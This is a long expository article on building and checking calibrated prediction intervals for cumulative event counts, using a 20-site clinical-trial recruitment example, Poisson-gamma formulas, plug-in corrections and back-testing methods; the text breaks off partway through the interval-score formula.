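# Calibrated prediction intervals for cumulative counts: formulas, simulation and quantile regression compared

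## What a prediction interval for a count promises

A cumulative count is the total number of events that build up over a period, such as the patients who join a clinical trial in a year or the deaths in an epidemic. Often it adds up the counts of several units, such as hospitals or counties. People who plan around such a total need more than a single-number forecast. A trial manager told to expect 400 more patients cannot tell whether to order drugs for 420 or 600, or how likely the trial is to fall short. Mountain and Sherlock (2019), in *Recruitment prediction for multi-centre clinical trials based on a hierarchical Poisson-gamma model*, cite estimates that as many as 86% of clinical trials miss their recruitment goals.

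The usual remedy is a prediction interval: a lower and an upper limit, with a stated probability that the outcome will fall between them.

Suppose a trial has 20 sites that all opened 100 days ago and have together enrolled 200 patients, with each enrolment counted as an event. The forecaster wants a 90% interval for the number of events in the next 200 days. The sites have averaged 2 events a day, or 0.1 per site per day, so the central forecast at that rate is 400. The limits are harder to calculate because they depend on how far the actual total could differ from 400, and for what reasons.

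### From a distribution to an interval

Every prediction interval is based on a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible count, such as 399 or 400 events. A quantile is the value below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability. A central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile and leaves a 5% chance of a miss on each side.

The equal split matters for counts because their distributions often have a long right tail. Menssen, Dammann and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data*, simulated symmetrical intervals for such counts. When the mean was low and the spread large, nearly all the outcomes outside the interval were above the upper limit. Such an interval can have the right overall coverage and still mislead someone worried mainly about running out of stock.

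A prediction interval differs from a confidence interval, although some books use one name for both. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true daily rate at the 20 sites. A prediction interval is a range for a future value, which is still a random variable when the forecaster makes the forecast (Chatfield, 1998, *Prediction Intervals*). Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace predictive distributions to a 1774 memoir by Laplace, and the term "prediction interval" to a 1953 paper by Proschan, who wanted to distinguish these intervals from those for population parameters.

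As data accumulate, the confidence interval for the rate shrinks toward a point, but the prediction interval for the count does not. Even if the forecaster knew that the true rate was exactly 2 a day, the count over the next 200 days could still be 385 or 412, and would rarely be exactly 400. A confidence interval for the mean is therefore too narrow to use as a range for the outcome, and more data will make the error worse.

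### Nine times in ten, over what?

Nominal coverage is the share of outcomes that an interval should contain, 90% in the example, and empirical coverage is the share it did contain. The trial will have only one outcome, so the 90% has to refer to a longer run of cases, which can be chosen in more than one way.

*Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of coverage. Conditional coverage is the probability that the interval contains the outcome, given the data observed. Unconditional coverage is the average of that probability over all the data sets the same process could have produced. If many trials have the same true rate of 2 events a day, some will by luck have 180 events in the first 100 days and others 220. A forecaster who saw 220 will centre the interval on 440, which is too high, and that interval is less likely to contain the outcome than one based on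 200 events. A method can therefore have 90% coverage on average while particular intervals have more or less. Forecasters can't tell whether their own interval is above or below 90%, because they don't know the true rate. Researchers usually study unconditional coverage because it is fixed for a given method and lets them compare methods.

Tian and colleagues call a method exact if its coverage equals the nominal level and conservative if its coverage is at least that level. A method for counts usually can't be exact, because counts are whole numbers. *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* (Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis, 2025) gives the example of an air-quality index with six possible values. The set of values 0, 1 and 2 has a probability of 0.89, adding the value 3 raises it to 0.98, and no set has a probability of 0.95. This matters for a single site over ten days,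 when the forecaster expects one event. It hardly matters for a total near 400, where each value near the ends of the interval has a probability of half a percent or less, so the forecaster can come very close to 90% coverage.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecasting method is calibrated if its empirical coverage matches its nominal coverage at every level for which it gives intervals, so that its 50% intervals contain 50% of the outcomes and its 90% intervals contain 90%. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are.

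Coverage and sharpness are each easy to achieve alone. A range from zero to infinity contains every outcome, so it is badly calibrated as a 90% interval because it covers 100%. A forecaster could still achieve 90% coverage by issuing that range nine times out of ten and a range that cannot contain the outcome the tenth time, but these intervals would give no information about the count. The single number 400 is the sharpest possible forecast for the trial, but it would be wrong about 98 times in 100 even if the true rate were known and only chance affected the count.

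Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Their simulation shows why calibration alone is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a "current state" at random and then an outcome scattered around that state. One forecaster saw the state and gave the correct distribution around it. Another ignored the state and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes, like a weather forecaster who quotes the climate averages for the month. Both were calibrated at the 90% level, with empirical coverage of 90.0% and 90.7%, so a coverage check could not distinguish them. But any user would prefer the informed forecaster, whose intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, compared with 4.65 for the other.

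*A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) still gives this rule as a central aim of probabilistic forecasting. Under the rule, narrower intervals are better only among methods that have already shown that they cover, so a forecaster checks calibration before comparing widths. Checking calibration takes a record of outcomes, whereas sharpness can be measured on the day of the forecast because it depends on the forecast alone.

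### Poisson and negative binomial counts

How wide should the interval be, then? The simplest answer comes from the Poisson distribution. If events happen independently of one another at a constant rate, the number in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k events is

P(Y = k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

where μ is the mean. The variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of μ: 10 for a mean of 100 and 20 for a mean of 400. Sums stay in the family too. If 20 independent sites each have a Poisson count, so does their total.

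The distribution is convenient, but it has no separate parameter for spread. Choosing the mean also fixes the interval's width, even if the data vary more or less than the distribution implies.

Real counts are often overdispersed, meaning that their variance exceeds their mean. Menssen and colleagues examined 49 sets of control groups from the Ames test, which counts mutated bacterial colonies in petri dishes. In most sets the variance exceeded the Poisson value, and in the worst case it was about 8.7 times as large. Relapse counts of multiple sclerosis patients showed milder overdispersion in 31 of 36 treatment centres. Overdispersion arises in the Ames data because dishes in one control group share a stock of bacteria and perhaps a technician, and these change from one experiment to the next. It arises in the relapse data because patients differ in their genes and their care. In the same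 researchers' simulations, the limits of classical quality-control charts, which assume that the variance equals the mean, covered as few as 58% of outcomes at a nominal 95%.

The negative binomial distribution allows for the extra spread by letting the rate itself vary. It works in two steps: first draw a rate from a gamma distribution (a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers), then draw a Poisson count with that rate. The result has

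variance = μ + κμ²

The first term is the Poisson variance. The second comes from the varying rate, and κ sets its size; as κ goes to zero, the distribution approaches the Poisson. The quasi-Poisson model is simpler and multiplies the Poisson variance by a constant φ, giving a variance of φμ. Both κ and φ are called the dispersion parameter, which can be confusing. At any given mean, either can be converted to the other using φ = 1 + κμ.

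They differ when the mean changes, as it always does with a cumulative count. With κ = 0.01, the variance at a mean of 40 is 56, only 1.4 times the Poisson value. At a mean of 400 it is 2,000, five times the Poisson value, and the standard deviation is about 45 instead of 20. So if one draw of the rate holds for the whole period, variation in the rate eventually exceeds chance variation as the total grows. A forecaster who finds that short-run counts are close to Poisson therefore cannot conclude that the long-run total will be too.

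It also matters whether the rate varies between sites or over time. Mountain and Sherlock study a standard recruitment model, due to Anisimov and Fedorov, in which each site has its own constant rate, drawn from a gamma distribution. Counts then vary more between sites than a Poisson distribution allows, because some hospitals are bigger or keener to recruit than others. But given the true rates, the future total over the same sites follows a Poisson distribution. Rates that drift over time would therefore make the next 200 days unpredictable, but large differences between the 20 sites alone would not.

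### The layers of uncertainty

The total can differ from the central forecast for four kinds of reason, and a prediction interval is reliable only to the extent that it accounts for them.

The first is chance in the events. Patients turn up when they turn up, and no amount of past data removes this scatter.

The estimated rate is also subject to error. The figure of 2 a day comes from 200 events in the first 100 days. Ten more events by chance would have raised the central forecast from 400 to 420, because the forecast period is twice as long as the record. A plug-in interval ignores this error because it treats the estimated parameters as the true values. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) fitted epidemic curves to early case counts and drew Poisson intervals around a single fitted curve, taking that curve as given. These nominal 90% intervals covered 14–16% of future daily counts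 and contained the peak of the epidemic in 2% of the runs.

That is an extreme case, and Chatfield thought this layer a minor one in general. Its effect on coverage is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations, and Chatfield expected it to be non-trivial mainly for series shorter than about 50, especially when a model with many parameters is used to forecast far ahead. The two positions are compatible, because forecasting a whole epidemic from its first few weeks combines the short record and long horizon that Chatfield excepted. The 20-site trial is an easier problem, with one steady rate to estimate, but its forecast also covers a longer period than its data.

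Influences that all units share add another layer of uncertainty. A rival trial may open and draw patients away from every site at once, or a holiday month may slow them all. When sites vary independently, the good and bad ones partly cancel in the sum, but a shared factor moves them all in the same direction, so its effect does not cancel. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) gives an example from weekly disease counts in Japanese prefectures. Its model predicted prefecture weeks without syphilis cases well, with an average probability of 0.456 against an observed share of 0.451. But its nominal 95% intervals for the national count, computed as if the prefectures were independent given the past, covered only 83% of weeks for syphilis and 81% for legionellosis, though 92% for amebiasis.

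Last, the model may be wrong, or may be right now and become wrong later. Chatfield recounts a study by Draper of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models often disagreed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance to uncertainty about the future within the chosen model, which is normally the only part that analysts count. Standard software leaves out much the same sources of uncertainty. According to *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), the usual intervals for time series typically reflect only random individual errors.

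Each layer that the forecaster leaves out makes the interval narrower, which is probably the main reason published intervals tend to be too narrow.

### Three ways to find the limits

Formulas compute the limits directly from a stochastic model, such as the negative binomial, using either its quantiles or the mean plus and minus a multiple of the standard deviation. They are quick to use and easy to check, but they are only as good as the model, and in their simplest form they give plug-in intervals.

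Monte Carlo simulation simulates the future thousands of times and takes the 5% and 95% quantiles of the simulated totals. It can handle models too complicated for a formula, and it can use new parameter values in each run so that the interval includes estimation error. This helps in practice. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (2026), plug-in intervals consistently had lower coverage than intervals from the bootstrap, a simulation method that refits the model to many artificial data sets.

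Quantile regression does not assume a distribution for the count. It uses past cases with known outcomes to fit one equation for the 5% quantile and another for the 95% quantile, and the two limits can lie at different distances from the central forecast. Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026), in *pintervals*, consider this asymmetry the method's strength and the need for careful specification its weakness. Quantile regression also requires many past cases. The 20 sites have one record of 100 days and no completed 200-day period, so a forecaster would first have to collect data from earlier trials to use the method there.

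## Deriving the interval from a formula

To get the limits from a formula, a forecaster needs a model that is simple enough to solve on paper but still allows the sites to differ. The usual choice for clinical trials is the Poisson-gamma model. Anisimov and Fedorov (2007) proposed it in *Modelling, prediction and adaptive adjustment of recruitment in multicentre trials* and checked it against many completed trials. The commercial program documented in JMP's *Patient Recruitment* fits the model to the enrolments so far and forecasts from the fitted values. The same algebra works outside medicine for any total over units whose rates are steady but unequal.

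### From site rates to a total

If λ_c is the enrolment rate at site c, the site's count over t days follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ_c t. The rates are draws from a single gamma distribution with shape α and rate parameter β:

λ_c ~ Gamma(α, β), with mean α/β and variance α/β²

The shape α measures how alike the sites are. Anisimov (2008) points out in *Using Mixed Poisson Models in Patient Recruitment in Multicentre Clinical Trials* that α equals 1 divided by the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the rates divided by their mean). For the 20-site trial, setting α = 10 and β = 100 gives an average rate of 0.1 patients a day, which matches the record, and a typical site differs from that average by about a third.

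In practice the forecaster estimates α and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed site counts most probable. If the 20 site counts averaged 10 with a variance of about 20, twice the Poisson value, the estimates would be near 10 for α and 100 for β. Before a trial starts, the forecaster has no counts to fit and has to get the values from similar trials. *Deep Learning-based Prediction of Clinical Trial Enrollment with Uncertainty Estimates* (2025) trains a neural network to predict the two gamma parameters from a trial's attributes.

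Next, the forecaster updates each site's rate with that site's own record. A gamma distribution updated with Poisson data is still a gamma distribution. If site c enrolled n_c patients in t days,

λ_c given the data ~ Gamma(α + n_c, β + t)

The starting distribution has the same effect as β extra days of observation in which the site enrolled α patients. A site with 18 patients in 100 days has a raw rate of 0.18 a day, but its updated mean is (10 + 18)/(100 + 100) = 0.14. A site with only 4 patients moves up from 0.04 to 0.07. Both move halfway to the average of 0.1 because the starting distribution and the site's record each count for 100 days.

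If all C sites opened on the same day and have enrolled N patients between them, the updated rates add up to another gamma variable:

Λ ~ Gamma(Cα + N, β + t)

In the example this is Gamma(400, 200), with a mean of 2 patients a day and a standard deviation of 0.1. Given Λ, the count over the next h days is Poisson with mean Λh. Averaging over the possible values of Λ gives a negative binomial distribution with

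mean m = h(Cα + N)/(β + t)

variance = m(β + t + h)/(β + t)

For h = 200 the mean is 200 × 400/200 = 400 and the variance is 400 × 400/200 = 800, so the standard deviation is 28.3. A 90% interval extends about 1.645 standard deviations each way, which gives 400 ± 47. Had the forecaster simply taken the rate to be exactly 2 a day, the variance would have been 400 and the interval 400 ± 33. (These are normal approximations. The exact negative binomial limits lie about one patient higher at both ends, because the distribution is slightly skewed.)

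### The same data counted twice

The wider interval allows for only half of the error in the rate. It is still a plug-in interval, because α and β are estimates.

Mountain and Sherlock prove that when all sites opened together, the fitted values always satisfy α/β = N/(Ct). The average rate in the fitted starting distribution therefore equals the average rate in the data, and the starting distribution contains no independent information about how fast the trial as a whole is recruiting. The formula nevertheless treats it as additional data. Gamma(400, 200) is the distribution a forecaster would have after watching the 20 sites enrol 400 patients in 200 days. The sites actually enrolled 200 patients in 100 days, and the starting distribution adds the same amount again by duplicating that record.

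The honest arithmetic is short. An estimate of the total rate from N patients in t days has variance N/t², here 200/100² = 0.02. Over 200 days that contributes 200² × 0.02 = 800 to the variance of the forecast error. Chance in the future arrivals adds 400, making 1,200 in all, or in general

variance of the forecast error = m(t + h)/t

The standard deviation is 34.6, so the 90% interval is 400 ± 57. The standard deviation also determines how often the narrower intervals contain the actual count. A half-width of 33 is only 0.95 standard deviations, and a half-width of 47 is 1.34.

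| Nominal 90% interval | Variance allowed for | Half-width | Limits | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson plug-in | 400 | 33 | 367 to 433 | about 66% |
| Poisson-gamma plug-in | 800 | 47 | 353 to 447 | about 82% |
| Corrected | 1,200 | 57 | 343 to 457 | 90% |

### Why more sites do not help

Mountain and Sherlock reached their correction through a theorem about large numbers of sites. Suppose the forecaster computes the p-quantile of the future total from the plug-in distribution. As the number of sites grows, the actual probability that the total falls below it, given the data, behaves like

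Φ( √(h/t) · Z + Φ⁻¹(p) · √((β + t + h)/(β + t)) )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and Z is a standard normal variable that represents the luck in the data so far.

The median shows the effect most clearly, because the second term vanishes when p = 0.5. If the time ahead equals the time observed, the actual probability that the outcome falls below the stated median is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so a forecaster who announces a median may be giving the 10% or 80% quantile. If the time ahead is much longer than the record, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1, and the outcome is almost certain to fall on one particular side of the stated median.

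The number of sites does not appear in the formula. How often the plug-in interval misses depends on h/t, the ratio of the time ahead to the time observed. With 2,000 sites instead of 20, the chance scatter in the future count and the error from the estimated rate would both be ten times as large. The total would be a hundred times as large, so the forecast would be more precise as a percentage of the total, but the interval would miss just as often.

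For forecasts of a date, such as when the next 200 patients will have enrolled, the relevant ratio is instead patients still to come over patients already enrolled. Extra sites do help in this case, because they increase the number already enrolled while the target stays the same.

To correct the interval, Mountain and Sherlock average the probability in the theorem over Z and solve for the quantile level that gives the right answer. Instead of p, the forecaster should use

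p* = Φ( √[ (β + t)(t + h) / ( t(β + t + h) ) ] · Φ⁻¹(p) )

For the upper limit in the example, the square root is √(200 × 300/(100 × 400)) = 1.225. Multiplying the usual 1.645 by this gives 2.015, so p* is 0.978. The forecaster therefore takes the 2.2% and 97.8% quantiles of the plug-in distribution. The product 2.015 × 28.3 is again 57.

In the normal approximation, β cancels out of the corrected interval, which then depends only on the total so far and the two lengths of time. This is useful when the fit breaks down. Mountain and Sherlock warn that with very few sites, the likelihood can keep rising as α and β grow without limit. This can happen when the site counts vary less than a Poisson distribution implies. The plug-in interval then shrinks to the Poisson one, ± 33 in the example, while the arithmetic above still gives ± 57. But their theorem is a large-sample result, and they do not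 expect it to hold for very small numbers of sites.

How much coverage the plug-in interval loses depends on β. Urbas, Sherlock and Metcalfe (2019), in *Interim recruitment prediction for multi-centre clinical trials*, fitted a model of this family to 20 cancer trials and centred their prior for α near 1.2, which implies sites far more uneven than those in the example. With α = 1.2 and the same average rate, β is 12, the plug-in interval is 400 ± 55 and its coverage is about 89%. Coverage is therefore lowest when the sites are similar, because the fitted starting distribution then counts as many days of data that nobody observed.

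Johnson (2020), in *Tolerance and Prediction Intervals for Non-normal Models*, avoids the gamma layer by modeling the gaps between successive arrivals in the trial as a whole. The formula also accounts for error in the mean gap. In the example, with exponentially distributed gaps, the method uses the difference between the logarithms of the past and future mean gaps, which has a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/400) = 0.087. The next 400 patients should take 200 days, with a 90% interval of about 173 to 231 days.

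### Sites that opened on different days

Few trials open all their sites at once. If site c has been open for t_c days, its updated rate is Gamma(α + n_c, β + t_c), and gamma variables with different second parameters do not add up to a gamma variable. The mean and variance of the total rate are still simple sums:

M = Σ (α + n_c)/(β + t_c)

V = Σ (α + n_c)/(β + t_c)²

Moment matching replaces the unknown distribution of the total with a gamma distribution that has the same mean M and variance V. Its shape is M²/V and its rate parameter is M/V, and the forecast is again negative binomial. Mountain and Sherlock prove that, for sums of this kind, every higher moment of the matched gamma is at least as close to the true value as that of a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. Anisimov recommended the approximation for ten or more sites. Anisimov and Oliver (2024), in *Patient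 recruitment forecasting in clinical trials using time-dependent Poisson-gamma model*, report a very good fit with as few as two or three sites.

The correction needs a single observation time, which Mountain and Sherlock take from the matched distribution by setting β + t* = M/V. Suppose ten of the 20 sites opened 150 days ago and ten opened 50 days ago, and every site enrolled 0.1 patients a day. The total is still 200 patients and M is still 2, but V rises from 0.010 to 0.0107. M/V is 187.5, so t* is 87.5 days, compared with the 100 days the sites have been open on average. Using t* instead of t widens the corrected interval from ± 57 to ± 60.

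### Testing the correction

Mountain and Sherlock tested both intervals on simulated trials of 400 days with 150 sites, α = 2 and β = 150, which gives 800 expected patients. In each run they drew the site rates, generated enrolments up to the forecast date, fitted α and β, and computed nominal 90% intervals for the rest of the trial. Because they knew the rates they had drawn, they could calculate exactly how likely the future total was to fall inside each interval. They averaged this probability over 2,000 runs for each forecast date, and did the same for two other patterns of site openings. The table gives the coverage in percent.

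| Days observed / ahead | All open on day 0: plug-in | Corrected | Openings spread evenly up to the forecast date: plug-in | Corrected | Half open only at the forecast date: plug-in | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 350 | 63.7 | 89.1 | 49.3 | 89.2 | 48.1 | 89.1 |
| 100 / 300 | 76.3 | 89.5 | 65.0 | 89.6 | 60.0 | 89.1 |
| 200 / 200 | 84.9 | 89.6 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 71.1 | 88.9 |
| 300 / 100 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 79.6 | 89.4 |
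| 350 / 50 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 84.2 | 89.6 |

The plug-in interval is adequate when little of the trial remains but poor when most of it lies ahead. Staggered site openings make it worse, because many sites have short records or none. In the worst case, the interval misses the actual count more than half the time. About half of the misses came from lower limits that were too high, and the rest from upper limits that were too low.

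The corrected interval has better coverage than the plug-in interval, but it is wider. After 50 days it was 246 patients wide on average, compared with 141 for the plug-in. By the halfway point the widths were 93 and 82.

The results hardly changed with 20 sites, as in the running example. The correction raised coverage from 59.2% to 89.7% after 50 days and from 84.1% to 90.0% at the halfway point. For the time needed to enrol 200 more patients, with 150 sites that opened together, it raised coverage after 50 days from 73.9% to 89.6%.

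These simulations draw their data from the model, so they check the mathematics more than the model's realism. Mountain and Sherlock also drew the site rates from a mixture of two gamma distributions, one with three times the mean of the other, while still fitting a single gamma. With site openings spread evenly and 50 days of data, the correction raised coverage from 52.2% to 89.9%. They then applied the method to a real cancer trial, using the 41 sites that had opened in the first eighth of the recruitment period. Enrolment at those sites left the plug-in interval just before the 60% mark but stayed inside the corrected one to the end, which is encouraging, although a single trial can't establish coverage.

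Anisimov was less concerned in 2008, citing simulations in which errors in the fitted parameters had a "practically negligible" effect on precision once a trial was past halfway. Mountain and Sherlock's figures imply that, at exactly halfway, 15 in 100 intervals miss instead of 10 if all sites opened together. A planner might accept that, but the effect is hard to call negligible with the two staggered patterns, where 22 and 29 in 100 miss.

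*Adaptive stopping and forecasting of screening, rescreening and randomisation* (Anisimov and Henderson, 2026) extends the Poisson-gamma formulas to trials that screen patients before randomising them (assigning them to a treatment by chance). It splits the future total into patients already in screening, whose successes follow binomial distributions, and patients yet to arrive, whose numbers come from a moment-matched gamma. A trial manager can use this split to decide when to stop admitting patients. In one simulated trial with a target of 100, 88 patients had been randomised by day 123 and 19 were still in screening. The probability that those 19 would be enough to reach the target was 99.1%, so admissions stopped, and the trial ended with 105 patients randomised. But all these formulas still plug in the fitted parameters as fixed values, so a long-range forecast from them will be too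 narrow for the reasons above.

### What a formula is good for

The negative binomial distribution is exact when α and β are known and the sites opened together. The corrected interval takes no more computing than the plug-in one, while bootstrap and Bayesian methods, which also allow for parameter error, take more. But speed matters less than it once did. Anisimov and Oliver report that 10,000 simulated runs of a trial with up to 100 sites take seconds. The time saved matters mainly to someone who needs thousands of forecasts, say for every country in every trial each night.

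Transparency is probably the greater advantage. In the example, readers can see that 800 of the 1,200 units of variance come from the estimated rate and only 400 from future chance. They can also use the formula to calculate how much waiting would narrow the interval. After another 100 days at the same pace, there would be 400 patients on record and 200 still expected, with a variance of 200 × 300/200 = 300. The interval for the final total would shrink from ± 57 to about ± 28.

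### Drifting rates

The formula assumes that each site recruits at a constant rate. Sites often start fast, because they already have eligible patients, and then slow down. This slowdown can be hard to see in the total when new sites keep opening. Urbas and colleagues simulated such a trial, with every site's rate decaying, and total enrolment looked like a straight line. The constant-rate model, which predicts that growth accelerates as sites open, badly overestimated later enrolment.

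Their remedy begins with a test that adds up the patients from the first half of each site's open period and compares the total with that from the second halves. With 100 patients expected in the first halves, about the size of the running example, the test detected a 30% fall in the rate 75% of the time and a 20% fall only 44% of the time. A rate 20% below the estimate would bring the 400 expected patients down to 320, well outside even the corrected interval, so a fall that the test misses more than half the time is enough to make the forecast fail.

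Real data showed the same delay. In a prostate cancer trial with 244 sites, the likelihood-ratio version of the test gave a p-value of 0.226 at the first forecast date, 0.021 at the second and below 0.001 after that. Urbas and colleagues also tried a single constant rate for the whole trial, ignoring the sites. Its first two forecasts of the trial's duration were centred at 3.67 and 1.84 times the true value.

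The algebra can cope with drift if the forecaster knows its shape. Anisimov and Oliver multiply every site's rate by a common function of time, r(t). The number of days a site has been open then gives way to the integral of r over those days, and moment matching goes through as before. They tried this on a simulated trial with 200 sites and a target of 1,000 patients, in which the rate decayed from 2.5 times its baseline to 0.2 times over 400 days. The trial reached its target on day 384. The forecasts made on day 200, with 80% intervals, were:

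| Data and model | Predicted completion (day) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, all data | 269 | 263 to 274 |
| Constant rate, last 60 days only | 287 | 279 to 295 |
| True shape of r(t) known | 391 | 363 to 425 |

The two constant-rate intervals are narrow and wrong by about 100 days. Dropping the old data hardly helped, because the rate kept falling after the forecast date. Only the third forecast succeeded, and Anisimov and Oliver acknowledge that it used knowledge no real forecaster has. They list six earlier papers that let rates vary over time. One of these, *A time-dependent Poisson-Gamma model for recruitment forecasting in multicenter studies* (2023), by Turchetta and colleagues, fits flexible curves called B-splines. Estimating the shape of the curve adds parameters with errors of their own, and Mountain and Sherlock say that their correction cannot yet account for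 those errors.

### Unknown opening dates

The formulas also need each future site's opening date. There is usually a plan, but sites rarely open on schedule. Anisimov and Henderson allow sites to open and close during the forecast period, though only on dates fixed in advance.

In simple cases, a formula can still account for uncertain opening dates. Anisimov derives the variance for a site that is equally likely to open on any day within a given window. Suppose the 20-site trial will add ten similar sites, each opening at some point in the next 100 days. Together they are expected to add 150 patients by day 200 of the forecast. If all ten were certain to open on day 50, the standard deviation of their contribution would be 19.4 patients. With independent random dates, it rises only slightly, to 21.6. If all ten are waiting for the same approval and will open together on one random date,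 it is 34.9, as large as the forecast error for the original 20 sites.

Real schedules mix firm dates, likely delays and backup sites that open only if enrolment falls short, and no convenient formula covers all three. Urbas and colleagues draw a random delay for each site and forecast enrolment from each simulated schedule. They stress that a full prediction interval should include uncertainty about the schedule.

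## Checking calibration against past outcomes

The coverage figures of 66% and 82% for the plug-in intervals are calculated on the assumption that the Poisson-gamma model is true. To learn how a method performs on real counts, a forecaster has to back-test it by forecasting each past period from the data available at its start and counting how many outcomes fell inside the intervals.

### Setting up the test

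A calibration check starts with choosing the target and the horizon, because a method's intervals can have good coverage over 30 days and poor coverage over 200. A company that has already finished 50 trials like the 20-site one could go back to day 100 of each and forecast the next 200 days. It should also fix the forecast dates before looking at any results, because someone who chooses them afterwards can easily leave out dates on which the method did badly.

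At each forecast date, the forecaster uses only what was known on that day. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a test is real-time only if the forecaster re-derives both the data and the model at every forecast date. Holding back a random part of the data is a weaker check. *Changing contribution of a shared neighbourhood pattern* (2026), a study of reported violence against women and girls in Medellín, withheld 428 of 2,850 yearly neighbourhood counts at random and compared them with 95% intervals. This shows how well the model fills gaps, but unlike a forecaster, the model could use later years to predict earlier ones.

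Revised data can also make a back-test misleading, though this is less obvious. Suppose the database now shows 200 patients enrolled by day 100, but the manager could see only 180 that day because some paperwork was late. The simple forecast for the next 200 days would have been 360. A back-test that uses the revised count would put the forecast at 400, and so would test the method with information nobody had on day 100.

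In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of data revisions on forecasts of case rates in 306 US hospital regions. They fitted their models twice for each forecast date, first with the data available then and again with the final data. Using the final data made average scores look up to 10% better and changed the ranking of the models. Two indicators built from insurance claims performed about equally on the final data, but one was better on the data available at the time.

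The bias can account for an entire result. An AI system that writes forecasting software appeared to beat the official US ensemble by 11% on COVID-19 hospital admissions. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that the system had used corrected data, while the ensemble had forecast in real time. The two performed equally well where the latest figure was later revised by at most 1%, and the system led by 31% where the revision was 25% or more. Nine of the 1,430 state-weeks made up 20% of the overall gap. A revised version of the system later ranked first in real time for all three diseases in the comparison, so the method may still be sound despite the flawed test.

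To avoid the problem, forecasters need a record of when each observation was reported as well as when the event occurred. The database in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* stores both dates, so users can reconstruct what was known on any past day. Forecasters also have to decide in advance which version of the outcome to score against. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* used the data as of 100 days after the study ended. Later versions, which included more late reports, would have worsened the average scores of all but one model.

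For each forecast the record should hold the interval limits, the median and preferably several other quantiles, with the outcome beside them.

### Coverage and percentiles

When calculating empirical coverage, the forecaster should count misses above and below the interval separately. If all ten misses in 100 forecasts are above the upper limit, coverage is 90%, but the trial runs out of drugs twice as often as planned.

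A method's prediction intervals can be well calibrated at one level but not at another. Gneiting and colleagues tested a standard time-series method on 5,136 wind speed forecasts. Its 90% intervals covered 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals covered 55.6%.

The probability integral transform checks all levels at once. It converts each outcome to its percentile in the predictive distribution. For example, the corrected forecast for the 20-site trial has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 34.6, so an outcome of 430 falls at about the 81st percentile. Under the Poisson plug-in forecast, which has a standard deviation of 20, the same outcome falls at the 93rd. If the forecasts are calibrated, a histogram of the percentiles is flat from 0 to 100, apart from chance variation.

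Small counts need an adjustment. If a site expects one patient in ten days, the probability of zero patients under a Poisson forecast is 0.37. Every outcome of zero falls at the 37th percentile and nothing can fall lower, so even a perfect forecast produces a histogram with gaps. The Medellín study uses the remedy that Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed in 2009, which spreads each outcome y evenly over the range from P(Y ≤ y − 1) to P(Y ≤ y). An outcome of one patient, for example, is spread between the 37th and 74th percentiles. *Warped Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series of Counts* (2021) instead draws one random point from that range, which is simpler but gives a slightly different histogram each time. For a total near 400, the range is only one or two percentage points wide, so the adjustment hardly matters.

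The table shows what four forecasters would find over a very long series of trials like the 20-site one if the actual forecast errors had a standard deviation of 34.6. Each middle column gives the percentage of outcomes that fall in that fifth of the predictive distribution.

| Forecast | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
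| Correct | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 90% |
| Too narrow (standard deviation 20) | 31 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 31 | 66% |
| Too wide (standard deviation 52) | 10 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 99% |
| Centred 30 patients too high | 51 | 22 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 78% |

If a histogram of the outcomes' percentiles in their forecast distributions is U-shaped, the intervals are usually too narrow. If it has a hump in the middle, they are usually too wide. A slope indicates bias, and when outcomes pile up at low percentiles, the forecasts were too high. Widening a biased interval restores coverage but doesn't remove the bias.

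A histogram can look almost flat even when every forecast is wrong. Gneiting and colleagues simulated an example invented by Hamill, in which a forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's are always too low, and the third's are always too wide. These errors nearly cancel when the forecasts are pooled, so the histogram is almost flat and the 90% intervals cover 89.5% of outcomes. The intervals are 3.62 units wide on average, compared with 3.29 for a forecaster who gets the distribution right.

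### Scoring the intervals

Because coverage ignores width, a comparison between methods needs a measure that includes both. During the COVID-19 pandemic many forecasters published only intervals, which ruled out scores that require the full distribution. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, therefore set out how to score intervals directly. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, and an outcome y, the interval score is

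(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer limit, if y is outside)

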